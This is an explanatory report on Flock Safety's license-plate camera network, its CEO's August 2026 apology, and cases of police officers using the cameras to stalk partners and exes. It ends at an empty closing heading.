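# Flock Safety's August 2026 apology for police misuse of its license-plate cameras

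## What is Flock Safety, and what can a police officer see with its cameras?

Flock Safety is a surveillance-technology company based in Atlanta, Georgia. Its main product is the automatic license-plate reader (ALPR), a roadside camera with software that reads the plate of every passing vehicle and stores it with the place, the time and an image. Police departments, homeowners associations, businesses and schools lease the cameras. Flock runs the largest network of such cameras that US police use. According to The Washington Post's August 2026 investigation, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, the company counts more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, 20 billion plate scans a month and 140,000 active users. That averages about 5,500 scans per camera per day.

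The Post's reporters also found at least 50 law-enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Investigators and prosecutors said the officers in 26 of those cases were spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, the exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote that month that abuse of the technology was "unacceptable" and announced new controls. Such misuse takes no special skill, because an officer with a log-in only has to type in a plate number to see where cameras have photographed the car.

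### One car, from photograph to search

Suppose a blue Toyota Corolla passes a Flock camera. The camera photographs the rear of the car but does not measure its speed, according to the Town of Zionsville, Indiana. "A car drives by, we take a picture," Langley has said of the technology. The camera is about the size of a shoebox and typically sits on a pole, with a solar panel for power and a cellular connection for sending data.

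Software then reads the characters on the plate and works out which state issued it, since two states can issue the same combination. Langley (2026) explained in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that Flock trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states and retrains them every week as designs change. The system gives each reading a confidence score. It labels low-confidence readings and does not send them to officers as alerts.

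Accounts differ on how well the cameras work on a fast road at night. The Post describes Flock's flagship camera, the Falcon, as able to read a speeding car's plate in darkness or heavy rain. Jon Polly, a security consultant interviewed for *Clocking Flock* in the trade magazine Security Management, was more skeptical. He said Flock uses more ordinary surveillance cameras than traditional plate-reading systems do, and that their accuracy depends heavily on light, weather and the speed of the car. Wrong alerts have led police to stop innocent drivers.

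The software also records the car's make, body type, color, and any bumper stickers or roof racks. Flock sold this feature for years as the "vehicle fingerprint" and now calls it "Vehicle Signature" on its *Flock LPR* page. The whole record goes to a cloud database that Flock manages.

To find out where the Corolla has been, an officer logs in, enters the plate and a time frame, and gives a reason for the search. Some agencies require more information than Flock does. *Dispatch Systems* (2024), a chapter of a police dispatch manual, requires staff to enter a reason, a case number and the type of offense. The search returns sightings, each with a photograph, a time and a place, which the officer can put on a map.

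An officer can search with only part of a plate number, or with a description such as "blue Toyota Corolla, bumper stickers", an example from The Texas Tribune (2026). A tool called FreeForm accepts descriptions in everyday language. Another function, convoy analysis, identifies vehicles that frequently travel together, so a search for one driver can also turn up the people that driver spends time with.

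Police searched by a car's appearance, for example, when they were hunting the gunman who killed two people at Brown University in December 2025. Police in Providence, Rhode Island, had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, but no plate number. They ran the description through more than 70 Flock cameras and 30 days of records (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*). The car had passed the cameras 14 times since the start of the month. One of the photographs showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company, and within a week they had traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

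Flock says on its product page that it does not use facial recognition and has no plans to. But some of its cameras can find people by description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports at least hundreds of such searches, including one for a "person on skateboard". These searches typically cover a smaller area than vehicle searches.

### Hot lists

A search covers past camera reads. To learn when the Corolla next turns up, an officer uses a hot list, a set of plates that triggers an automatic alert when a camera reads one of them.

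The standard hot lists come from the National Crime Information Center, a shared FBI database that includes stolen vehicles, missing people and wanted people. Local agencies add and remove most of the plates, and the FBI distributes the compiled lists. However, only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, can add anyone to the "Immigration Violator" list, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-rights group. Flock's system checks both the plate and the issuing state against the list before sending an alert. The officer who receives it is supposed to confirm the plate by eye before stopping anyone.

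Any user can also create a custom hot list and share it, and a vehicle on it needs no connection to a suspected crime, according to Footnote4a, a surveillance watchdog group that the Texas Tribune consulted. Police in Hewitt, a town near Waco, Texas, used a hot list to protect a victim of domestic violence. They added the car of a man who was under a protective order, and an alert let officers step in as he approached the victim's home. But an officer could use the same feature to track an ex-wife, by listing her car and getting an alert whenever she drove past a camera.

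### Who owns the records, and who gets a log-in

Flock says that each customer owns the records from its own cameras and decides who may see them. But Stanley (2025), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reported that Flock's default agreement with police departments gives the company a license to share people's plate data. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found an agreement that let Flock use material "for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion" and keep data for five years. In August 2026, Langley conceded that some of the contract language had confused the public but insisted that customers had always owned the data. Two lawyers whom Gioino interviewed pointed out that a city can own its data and still have given Flock a right to use it.

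An officer can look only as far back as the retention period, which is the number of days the system keeps plate records before deleting them. Flock set the default at 30 days when it was founded and cut it to seven in August 2026. Existing customers keep their current period unless they change it. State law can override the default, and New Hampshire requires deletion within minutes. The system also keeps a permanent audit log of who searched for what and why.

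Flock lets the leaders of each police agency decide which officers get log-ins. Those officers don't need a warrant to run a search. Civil-liberties groups have asked for a warrant requirement, but a Flock spokesman told the Post that the company isn't "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant". The courts may impose one. *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge had thrown out evidence from one such search. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

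### How a small town's log-in reaches thousands of cameras

Police had plate readers on their patrol cars long before Flock existed. Flock's system differs mainly in how far a search can reach. Every camera sends its records to a database that Flock manages, so giving one town's officers access to another town's cameras mostly requires changing a setting.

According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), an agency's administrator, who manages its Flock accounts, can share its records with one other agency, all agencies within a given radius, agencies across the state, or nobody. The agency can also join National Lookup, a nationwide pool of agencies whose officers can search one another's cameras. Flock has switched off National Lookup in states that forbid sharing across state lines, such as California.

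According to the same statement, National Lookup accepts only a complete plate number. A search for "blue Corolla, bumper stickers" should therefore reach only the cameras that other agencies have shared through the narrower settings, though there can still be many of these. A year later, Gioino described officers searching by color or bumper sticker across thousands of jurisdictions at once. In Texas, the state police had sharing agreements with 206 local agencies by the end of July 2026, up from 122 in February.

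Even small agencies can search far more cameras than they own. EFF analyzed millions of Flock searches and found that the police force of Buford City Schools, a Georgia district with about 6,000 students, had run more than 375 of them to check whether families really lived in the district. Some of those searches covered more than 5,800 networks, each of which is one customer's set of cameras. Ridgeland, Mississippi, has a little over 50 cameras and can search more than 20,000. In May 2025, a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman who had had an abortion. The search covered 6,809 networks and 83,345 cameras, by EFF's count, and 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* showed that some of the cameras were as far away as Washington state and Illinois.

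What an officer can see depends far more on how many other agencies have agreed to share their data than on how many cameras the officer's department owns. Some agencies seem not to have thought about whether to share. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management that some plate-reader platforms share data broadly unless an agency decides otherwise. He cited a police chief who said he hadn't known that his department had joined a nationwide lookup. Atstupenas argued that in a wide network, the weakest policy of any member ends up governing everyone's data.

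### Sightings are not continuous tracking

Flock's cameras photograph the Corolla only when it passes one, whereas a GPS tracker would report its position every few seconds. Flock relied on this distinction in a statement to the Augusta Free Press, a Virginia news site, which said that plate readers take point-in-time photos and cannot continuously track anyone's movements.

The best evidence on how large the gaps are comes from Norfolk, Virginia, where two residents sued over the city's 176 cameras. Courthouse News reported that over four months in 2025 the cameras photographed one plaintiff's car 475 times, or about four times a day, and the other's 325 times, or a little under three times a day. A federal judge noted that the photographs were a few miles and 40 to 50 minutes apart, and he ruled in January 2026 that the system could not follow all of a person's movements. He also warned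 that his conclusion could change as cameras become more numerous and capable, according to the local public broadcaster WHRO (2026). Norfolk's police chief had wanted dense coverage from the start. The Institute for Justice, the law firm behind the suit, quotes him as saying that "it would be difficult to drive anywhere of any distance" without passing a camera.

As Flock says, its cameras don't track a car continuously the way GPS does. How much the gaps between sightings protect a driver depends on who is looking. A former husband who knows where the driver works, where her parents live and which road leads to the day care could infer much more than a stranger from a sighting of her car on Main Street at 8:10 in the morning. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Gioino that enough sightings can reveal where a person sleeps, works and worships. A hot-list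 alert also gives an officer the car's location at that moment, which is probably the part of GPS tracking that a stalker would value most.

### The company and its rivals

Langley, an electrical engineer, founded Flock in 2017 with two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, after a string of break-ins in his Atlanta neighborhood. The first camera was an Android phone in a rainproof box. Homeowners associations were the first customers and still made up more than 40 percent of the business four years later. Police contracts later dominated.

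Flock leases its cameras for around $3,000 each per year, which small departments can afford, especially with outside funding. Hewitt spends $9,600 a year on its 21 cameras, and a Texas state grant covers the other $38,400. The Texas Tribune puts the number of police agencies using Flock at about 5,000, and Security Management puts it at 7,000, out of more than 17,000 nationwide. The company's camera total is at least plausible, because DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps plate readers, puts the number at more than 100,000.

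In March 2025 Flock Safety (2025) announced annual recurring revenue of more than $300 million, up 70 percent in a year, and a valuation of $7.5 billion. Annual recurring revenue had passed $500 million by the first half of 2026. A funding round in April 2026 valued the company at $8.3 billion according to Gioino, or $8.4 billion according to *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026). More than half of new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers, including drones, video cameras and gunshot detectors.

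Flock's staff shrank by 18 percent through voluntary departures in October 2026, and on December 2 the company announced that it would cut another 391 of its 1,409 jobs. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) attributes the cuts to slower-than-expected growth and adds that the company did not name officers' misuse as a reason. Primack, however, links the company's difficulties to the misuse and to cities canceling contracts over it and other controversies.

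Plate readers date from 1976, long before Flock, which now has many competitors. By 2022 about 40 percent of US police agencies used plate readers. Axon, better known for Tasers, sells Fleet 3, and Leonardo, a security contractor, sells ELSAG. Motorola Solutions' *VehicleManager 8.0 User Guide* lists much the same functions as Flock's: hot lists, alerts, data sharing, and recognition of a car's make, model and color. Flock says its network is ten times larger than its nearest competitor's.

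Police have also misused other companies' products. Of the cases that the Post analyzed, 46 involved Flock's system and the rest involved competing products. In one of the latter, according to a police report, a Florida deputy put a young actress on a watch list in a tool called Guardian and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. A city that replaces Flock with a competitor may therefore keep much of the risk. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* reported that Denver chose a competitor whose system has no nationwide search, which at least limits how far one officer can look. Other cities may have done worse. Experts quoted in *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) pointed to some that left Flock for rivals, a few of which are even less open about the data they collect.

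## What did Flock's chief executive admit in August 2026?

In CNN's *Interview With Flock Founder and CEO Garrett Langley* (2026), which aired on August 13, Langley apologized to people who felt that police had used Flock's cameras against them, saying "I'm sorry that the system has failed you." He admitted in interviews that day that victims usually had to report misuse themselves, and that Flock should require a safeguard it had previously left to each police department. He mainly blamed officers who abuse their power, wanted states to punish them more severely, and did not accept that Flock's product had caused the misuse. When the host asked whether Flock itself took accountability, he answered that "the whole industry does."

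### His position before August

Langley used to argue that a technology company shouldn't set the rules for police. He said in August that, as the head of a private company, he hadn't known "if it's my job to say how long data should be retained," a remark Joel Feder quoted in *Flock Admits Failures That Put Innocent People at Risk* (2026). When the broadcaster 9News asked about his role in controlling how police used the data, Langley gave much the same answer and said he would contact the appropriate officials about misuse. Notebookcheck's *I don’t think it’s my job* pointed out in July 2026 that those officials would probably belong to the department that was misusing the data.

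Flock's chief executive was harsher about the company's critics. Stanley reported that in a December 2025 email to police customers, he accused them of wanting to "normalize lawlessness." He also called DeFlock, a camera-mapping project, a "terroristic organization." Schneier noted in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) that by July 2026 he had apologized for calling privacy advocates terrorists, so the apology to victims was his second of the summer.

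In April 2026 Langley discussed misuse in a TED talk in Vancouver. According to the prepared text in Police1's *TED2026* (2026), police had arrested three officers the previous year for misusing Flock, mainly to track a former partner. Langley called this "horrible" and added that in each case "our own audit logs found it." Flock Safety (2026) says he then held a question-and-answer session with TED's chairman, Chris Anderson. When asked there whether the use of his system ever made him uncomfortable, Langley brought up a police chief in northern Georgia who had tracked an ex-partner. He said the chief was "probably a bad person" and was going to do it "one way or another." Langley weighed such cases against the more than one million investigations that Flock says it supported in a year and concluded, The Washington Post reported, that "this is a trade-off that I can make."

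Langley also mentioned a trade-off in the prepared speech, but there he was weighing government photographs of license plates against the abduction of children. He described officers' misuse as an acceptable trade-off only in his answer on stage.

Both of his claims about the Georgia chief are doubtful. The case resembles that of Marci Bakely, whose former boyfriend, a police chief, looked up her car and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times, according to search logs cited by the Post. He worked 15 miles from her home and ran many of the searches between midnight and 4 a.m. Without a plate-reader network, he would have had to follow her or hide a tracker on her car, which takes more effort and is easier to notice. The chief himself, not an audit log, first alerted Bakely when he texted her that he had used a Flock camera. Investigators turned to the logs later, and he died before his trial.

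By July 30 Langley was conceding more. In an interview described in Feder's *Flock’s CEO Admits Police Abuse ‘Is a Problem.’ Then Defends His Company* (2026), he said "the abuse is a problem" and that Flock needed to get it "down to zero." But he also called the level of abuse "incredibly low" relative to the million cases he said police had solved with the technology in a year. That comparison can include only detected misuse. He had made larger claims before, including a prediction to Forbes that Flock's cameras would eradicate almost all US crime in less than ten years. Techdirt's *Flock Safety Claims It Can Rid The US Of Crime* mocked that prediction.

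In the same July interview, Langley defended the 30-day retention period. He asked Feder to suppose that cutting it to 14 days would mean 30 percent fewer solved crimes, leaving roughly 300,000 more victims without justice. The Drive, the car website that published the interview, noted that it had received no source for the figures. Langley said a city's mayor and council should set the period because voters had elected them to decide such questions.

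### From the Post's investigation to the apology

The Post published its investigation a few days later and quoted Langley as saying, "We're not going to change humans, and humans make bad decisions." He said that misuse was inevitable and that Flock was concentrating on tools to catch the perpetrators afterward. Eva Galperin, EFF's director of cybersecurity, also called abuse "inevitable," but she said officers were abusing the system even though Flock had already claimed to have guardrails.

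Flock had seen the findings before publication and promised to announce "better filters and tools" soon. Tech Brew's *Flock’s CEO admits to an abuse problem* criticized Langley for being vague about such plans in the July interview.

More cases came to light before the announcement. The Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm behind the Norfolk suit, had compiled some of the cases that the Post examined. Its database of plate-reader abuse, on a page dated August 12, lists the place, date, type of abuse and camera brand for each case. The firm has kept adding to the database, which also includes mistaken police raids and stops, so the number of entries is not a count of rogue officers. In the same week, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, four of them officers, over accusations that they had searched for friends and family and let an outside officer use the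 city's cameras. Rankin and Lauer reported the firings in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026), an Associated Press story.

On August 13 Langley announced the new controls in a blog post and interviews. He addressed the post to police customers and thanked them for their help in finding missing people and stolen cars. He wrote that abuse "at any level, is unacceptable" and, near the end, "We are not perfect." But he did not apologize in the post or mention stalking or the women whom officers had tracked.

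Under the heading "Why Now?" he attributed the changes to "years of work and deliberation." That is partly true. Since July 2025 Flock had let agencies require a case code, a number that ties each search to a specific case. Since April 2026 it had offered Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual searches to an agency's administrator. But public pressure probably explains why Flock decided to make both mandatory within two weeks of the Post's investigation.

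### "I'm sorry that the system has failed you"

Langley apologized when CNN host Pamela Brown asked what he would say to people who felt "victimized by Flock's technology" and didn't trust the changes to protect them. "The short message would be, I'm sorry," he said. He said he was sorry that the system had failed them and that they no longer trusted the police department whose job was to protect them. He also said he hoped that what happened to Bakely, whom Brown was about to interview, would never happen again, "and definitively not with our product."

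*Flock Safety CEO apologizes for license plate reader misuse, announces policy changes* (Tarpley, 2026), a report for the North Carolina television station WECT, then quoted the same words without the question. It presented them as an apology for cases in which police agencies had misused the technology. CBS News' *Flock CEO apologizes for cases where surveillance technology was abused* (2026) described Langley's apology similarly. On CNN, however, he did not name anything that Flock had done wrong. "The system" could mean Flock's search system or the police and courts that should have protected the victims. His next sentence, about the police department, suggests that he meant something broader than Flock.

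Brown asked Langley directly whether Flock took accountability, and Langley answered about the whole industry. He then described a woman in Ohio who disliked the cameras. After asking her many questions, he said, he realized that "it was not about the camera. It was about trust," because she didn't trust the police. When CNN (2026) replayed the clip on August 18, one panelist called it "a terrible answer." Langley's distinction is hard to maintain, because a woman who distrusts the police has good reason to object to a camera that lets them see where she has driven.

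Bakely, who appeared on CNN after Langley, was less critical of Flock than many of its critics. She said she couldn't necessarily blame the company, comparing that to holding gunmakers responsible for shootings. But she wanted much stronger safeguards, and she asked what a locked-out officer would have to do to regain access. She agreed with Langley that misuse should bring criminal charges, but said that in her case she would have had to report the chief of police to the police.

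Langley also told Bloomberg that week that "we're not Big Brother" and said his company built its cameras to improve public safety and reduce crime, according to TechRadar's *Flock CEO says 'we're not Big Brother'*. He complained to Semafor, a news site, about a "misconception that we are some evil entity," as Capelouto reported in *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops* (2026).

### Officers, departments or Flock's own design

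Langley's view of who was at fault hardly changed between April, when he blamed a bad person, and August, when he blamed officers who betray the public's trust. He told CNN that officers usually only lose their jobs for misuse and that it "should carry criminal charges." He also wanted state regulators to require auditing for all police technology, and said none of the other systems had it. Yet he had just mentioned more than 7,000 potential abuses that California had detected in its motor-vehicle database, which suggests that someone was checking that database for misuse.

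He was easier on police departments. He said Flock had always logged every search, but in a department with 1,000 officers the log is "just too big" for anything beyond spot checks. "Historically, it is the victim that has to report the abuse," he said. This was probably his most important admission, because it undercut his earlier defense of the company. In April he had credited the audit logs with finding the misuse, and in July he had told Feder that all the recent cases were coming to light "because our system is flagging" them. The July claim fits some cases. Savannah's police department, for instance, said it had learned of the misuse there through Flock's audit tool.

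Langley came closest to faulting Flock's design when he talked about case numbers. The ACLU and EFF had argued that police should need an active case number to run a search. "They're right. I think it should be required," he told the BBC, in remarks that Feder quoted. The Post had found that Flock largely let departments decide whether to switch on settings that might deter misconduct. By making some of those settings compulsory, Langley accepted in practice that leaving them optional had not worked. He had also acknowledged to Feder that for years Flock did not require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity when they log in.

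His position changed most on who should set the rules. In an interview for Duffy's CNN article, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*, he said he had come to think that Flock had "a responsibility, maybe an obligation even," to set the standard. He added that Flock's real customer was the community, even if police paid the bills. He admitted to Capelouto that communities expected more of Flock than he had.

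Langley also recommended keeping records for seven days, two weeks after suggesting that a 14-day limit would leave hundreds of thousands of crimes unsolved. He wrote that police run more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate within a week. He also announced a way for detectives to preserve records in longer investigations, which may address part of his earlier concern. Seven days is the new default, but cities can still choose a longer period.

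None of this explains why Flock took so long. Langley told Brown that the problem had "existed far before Flock started." When she asked why nobody had done more about it sooner, he described the limits of audit logs. But if police misuse of databases is an old problem, Flock could have planned for it. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen that officers would run searches for private reasons.

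Langley also made no concession on searches without a warrant. Robert Frommer, a senior attorney at the Institute for Justice, told Rankin and Lauer that the changes were "window dressing" because police officers, not judges, would still decide whom to search for. In his TED talk, Langley had treated the legal question as settled, saying that more than thirty courts had found plate readers constitutional.

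Langley's August admissions also concerned officers who searched for personal reasons, but not searches that a department defends as police work. The sheriff in Johnson County, Texas, said his office's search for a woman who had had an abortion was a welfare check. Langley told police that 404 Media's reporting on that search was "entirely false," and the publication accused him of lying.

### After the apology

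Later in August, Langley began calling for "compromise" between privacy and public safety. *Flock wants privacy to meet surveillance halfway* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, quotes him as saying that people who talk about only one of the two are "prioritizing the wrong thing." Malwarebytes replied that the public had already been doing the compromising. Langley did not sound chastened in an interview for NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, where he said he went to bed every night "very proud of the impact we have in the world."

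By October he sounded much as he had in April. On October 14, while protesters rallied outside, he spoke at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. He argued that if people want criminals to be held accountable, "we shouldn't pause progress," a remark TechRadar quoted in the title of *Flock CEO says ‘we shouldn’t pause progress’ of its ALPR cameras*. He attributed part of the backlash to misinformation on social media and said that Flock's "big opportunity" was to "better control our story." As an example, he cited an Illinois council member who, he said, had canceled a city's contract over facial recognition, which Flock does not offer.

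Langley also said at the conference that Flock had never dropped a customer over abuse of its cameras. He said Flock would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law, but that most of the debate was about cases like "two officers out of fifty," as Constantin reported in *Flock’s CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this policy, because cutting off a whole department over two officers would punish the other 48, along with residents whose stolen cars the department might have found. Flock would also lose the department's business.

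The policy is much harder to apply when the person accused of misuse runs the department. After a prosecutor filed a complaint against him, an Idaho sheriff kept looking up his wife's car several times a day for weeks, according to the Post. The sheriff said he was checking the system's reliability. Idaho's attorney general did not charge him, saying his office could not prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt and that the state does not treat plate-reader misuse as a crime in itself. If Flock waits for proof that a customer knowingly broke the law, it may have to keep customers like this one. It could instead enforce its contracts, in which police departments agree to use the system only for "bona fide investigations."

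## How did officers misuse the cameras, and how were they caught?

In most of the known cases, an officer repeatedly looked up the car of a spouse, a partner or an ex. Officers ran anywhere from a handful of searches to thousands, and their departments rarely noticed. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a list of cases that runs to November 2026, reports that most were discovered only after victims went to the police, usually with a broader stalking complaint. Most cases are recent, and courts have yet to rule on many of the accusations.

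### Braselton, Georgia

According to search logs, Michael Steffman of the Braselton police ran the roughly 600 searches for Marci Bakely and her daughter. He and Bakely met on Tinder in 2022. She told The Washington Post that he became controlling after a few months, reading through 13 years of her Facebook history, making her block men who had left comments and demanding access to her doorbell camera. They broke up in late 2023, but he kept texting to ask where she had been, and sometimes said he had already "looked it up."

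When she pressed him for an explanation in July 2024, he admitted to looking her up with a Flock camera, called it a lapse in judgment and promised not to "ever look again." The logs show searches over about 13 months, ending in August 2025, so he probably ran most of them after that promise. According to WABE's *Georgia police chief charged with using license plate readers to stalk*, he became chief in April 2025. If the logs are right, the town promoted him while the searches were going on.

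Bakely asked a court for a restraining order in August 2025, writing that Steffman "uses the traffic (Flock) cameras to track my location." The judge found Steffman's conduct "concerning" but denied her request because she had no evidence of current stalking. The best evidence was the log of his searches, which was available to the department Steffman ran but not to Bakely.

The judge suggested that she complain to the county sheriff, whose office brought in state investigators. The investigators arrested Steffman on November 19, 2025. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Braselton Police Chief for Harassment and Stalking* (2025) lists charges of stalking, harassing communications and violating his oath, along with multiple counts of misusing plate readers. It also says he had harassed and stalked several people. He resigned the same day and was out on bond within an hour of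 being booked, according to North Gwinnett Voice's *Braselton police chief resigns, later arrested after earlier protective order attempt*.

Steffman died at home in April 2026, in what officials said was a suicide, so no court ruled on the charges. The Institute for Justice also lists a second Braselton officer, whom the town fired and referred for prosecution over alleged searches in 2024 and 2025 for people he knew personally.

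### Indianapolis

Indianapolis police did not regularly check what officers were searching for until the summer of 2026, Chief Tanya Terry admitted to the Post that August. The newspaper had found in public records that one officer appeared to have tracked vehicles used by his wife and two close acquaintances. He had searched for the plates 3,759 times in ten months, or about 12 times a day, according to Post reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026).

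Hedrick (2026) reported in *IMPD Officer Suspended Over Flock Use* on August 13 that Terry had suspended an officer without pay over hundreds of searches. An audit of the whole department then found more cases. On September 23, the county prosecutor, Ryan Mears, announced charges of fraud and official misconduct against five officers, one of whom had already resigned. Mears said, "A lot of this was initiated by The Washington Post."

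The most serious accusations concern Jonathan Schultz, an 18-year veteran. He faces 26 charges, including stalking, according to KFYI's *Indianapolis Police Officers Face Charges For License Plate Reader Misuse* (2026), and investigators say he looked up at least 11 women over three years. He allegedly met one of them when she reported a stolen car, and was sending her flirtatious texts by that night. Prosecutors say he told another woman he was an FBI agent and, over about seven weeks, arrived at her gym within an hour of her at least nine times. He allegedly looked up a third woman 178 times and turned up at her gym, a Smoothie King and a Walmart. The alleged Walmart encounter was in September, when the department's audit was already under way. ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026) reports, citing court records, that he left a note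 on the car of a woman he had met at a gym.

Matthew Binford is accused of searching for his ex-wife's plate more than 1,000 times between April 2024 and April 2025. He told investigators that he used the credentials of a colleague who had logged in on Binford's laptop during a training exercise. The log would therefore have shown the wrong officer's name. The department has since adopted single sign-on, according to WRSW's *Five Indianapolis officers face misconduct charges over use of Flock cameras* (2026). That should make it harder to reuse a colleague's password, but may not help if the colleague stays logged in on someone else's laptop.

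One of the other officers allegedly tracked her wife's ex-wife, and another allegedly tracked fellow officers, including one she had dated. Terry recommended firing the four who had not resigned. The Institute for Justice's list shows no verdict in any of the five cases.

### Menasha, Wisconsin

The Marshall Project (2026) reported that the case against Cristian Morales, an officer in Menasha, involves only five unauthorized searches. According to an investigator's affidavit cited by the Post, he used Flock to check whether his pregnant girlfriend had gone to a clinic for an abortion. He allegedly texted her that he had verified she hadn't gone, and added, "You continue to lie." The investigator also accuses him of contacting the clinic to get her medical records, confronting her at home and calling her up to 19 times a day.

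According to the criminal complaint, Morales admitted to the searches and blamed bad judgment, desperation and a lack of sleep. He had labeled them "welfare" checks in Flock. The Texas sheriff whose office searched for a woman who had had an abortion also called that search a welfare check. A supervisor could not tell from the label alone whether an officer was worried about a woman's safety or was spying on her. Five searches would also hardly stand out in a busy department's log.

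The woman took her complaint to a different police department. Prosecutors charged Morales with misconduct in public office in January 2026, and he pleaded not guilty. His trial was due that summer, but the Institute for Justice still lists him as on leave and charged.

### Riverside County, California, and Jerome County, Idaho

Alexander Vanny, a former sheriff's deputy in Riverside County, received the longest sentence reported by either the Post or the Institute for Justice. A jury convicted him in December 2025 on ten charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison in February 2026.

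Plate searches were only part of the case against Vanny. Prosecutors said he had spent months "stalking" and "humiliating" his former fiancée, including by following her around town and hiding a camera in her roommate's bathroom. According to the Institute for Justice, after police arrested him on an accusation of kidnapping her, he used Flock to track one of her friends. His attorney told the Post that the case focused on a photograph Vanny took of the license plate of a man who had driven away with her, and that he had acted out of concern. The six-year term is therefore a poor guide to what a court would impose for plate searches alone.

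George Oppedyk, the sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, looked up his wife's car and said he was checking the system's reliability. The Institute for Justice puts the number of searches in the hundreds. The state attorney general never charged him. Oppedyk left office in April 2026, more than two years before his term ended. His successor, Gary Taylor, asked in an interview with the Post what would deter other officers if a sheriff could do this without getting into trouble.

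### Whom officers tracked, and the reasons they gave

The vast majority of the targets the Post identified are women, but the officers are more varied. A sheriff's investigator in Albany County, New York, faces charges over more than 4,000 searches, about 3,000 of them for her ex-girlfriend's car. In Florida and North Carolina, authorities accuse three women who worked in law enforcement of each tracking her husband's or boyfriend's ex-wife or estranged wife. A 911 dispatcher in Mansfield, Ohio, used the cameras to find a woman and ask for her phone number.

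Many targets worked in law enforcement too. In Joliet, Illinois, prosecutors charged a lieutenant who allegedly tracked a female officer 153 times. The police department in Greer, South Carolina, fired a corporal after an audit indicated that he had tracked a subordinate he used to date. Police officers know the system exists and keeps a log, so they may be more likely than other victims to realize they are being tracked. If so, the known cases overstate how often officers track their colleagues.

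Some officers ran searches for other people. Police in San Jose, California, fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a victim of domestic violence for her abuser. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief allegedly told other officers to monitor his ex-wife while she was seeking an order of protection against him. The Institute for Justice also lists a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system. Revoking one officer's access may not prevent misuse if a colleague is willing to run searches for him.

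The searches continued for anywhere from days to years. An officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, looked up his ex-girlfriend 28 times in ten days. In Haines City, Florida, police arrested an officer for allegedly searching for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times over 22 months. The highest count on the list comes from Lufkin, Texas, where authorities accuse an officer of searching more than 10,000 times for an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances. A grand jury indicted him on 100 felony counts, and the department switched off all its Flock cameras.

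All these officers had to give a reason for each search, but Flock did not check whether the reason was true. Documents the Post reviewed show that many officers, including those with legitimate purposes, typed one vague word such as "investigation." An officer who wanted to hide a personal search could do the same without standing out.

Coty Hall, a former officer in Niceville, Florida, defended personal searches as normal. An internal investigation found that he had made 192 inappropriate searches, some of them for a fellow officer he had been involved with. He told the Post that "pretty much everybody uses that computer system" improperly and that the department didn't audit it enough. His former chief replied that an audit had found only one person breaking the rules. Hall has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but other departments, including Indianapolis's, found several offenders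 once they looked.

### What the tracking did to victims

Before Bakely knew about Flock, she tried to find out how Steffman was following her. She installed three cameras around her home, waved a hidden-camera detector over every wall and took her car to a mechanic three times to have it scanned for trackers. She found nothing, because the cameras that photographed her were on public roads, including the road she took to the supermarket.

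Officers could also use the cameras to get around precautions a victim had taken. In Kechi, Kansas, a woman had kept the location of her children's day care from her ex-husband, police lieutenant Victor Heiar. She told investigators that he later described it to her, along with the restaurant where she had celebrated her birthday. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking. In Stow, Massachusetts, the police department filed a criminal complaint against an officer for allegedly searching for a former partner, who said she had changed her identity to escape his abuse.

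In a few cases, officers also used threats or violence. Jarmarus Brown, an officer in Orange City, Florida, called his girlfriend on FaceTime to show her videos of her car, according to a sheriff's report. An investigator alleged that he once grabbed her in her apartment and reminded her that he carried a gun. When she threatened to call the police, he allegedly answered, "The police are already here." 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* found that he had also searched for her mother's plate at least 24 times and her father's at least 15 times.

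Some women started driving relatives' cars to try to avoid the cameras. A sheriff's deputy in Wisconsin, whose plate a fellow deputy had searched 16 times in one day, told the Post that she didn't leave her house for a week. Another Wisconsin woman wrote in a petition for a restraining order that she lived in a "constant state of fear and unease."

Eva Galperin of EFF told the Post that an abuser wants to seem "omniscient and omnipotent," and that this works even when the officer isn't looking because the victim only has to believe he could be watching at any moment. The gaps between sightings offer these women little comfort. A few correct guesses about where a woman has been may be enough to convince her that the officer sees everything.

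### How the searches came to light

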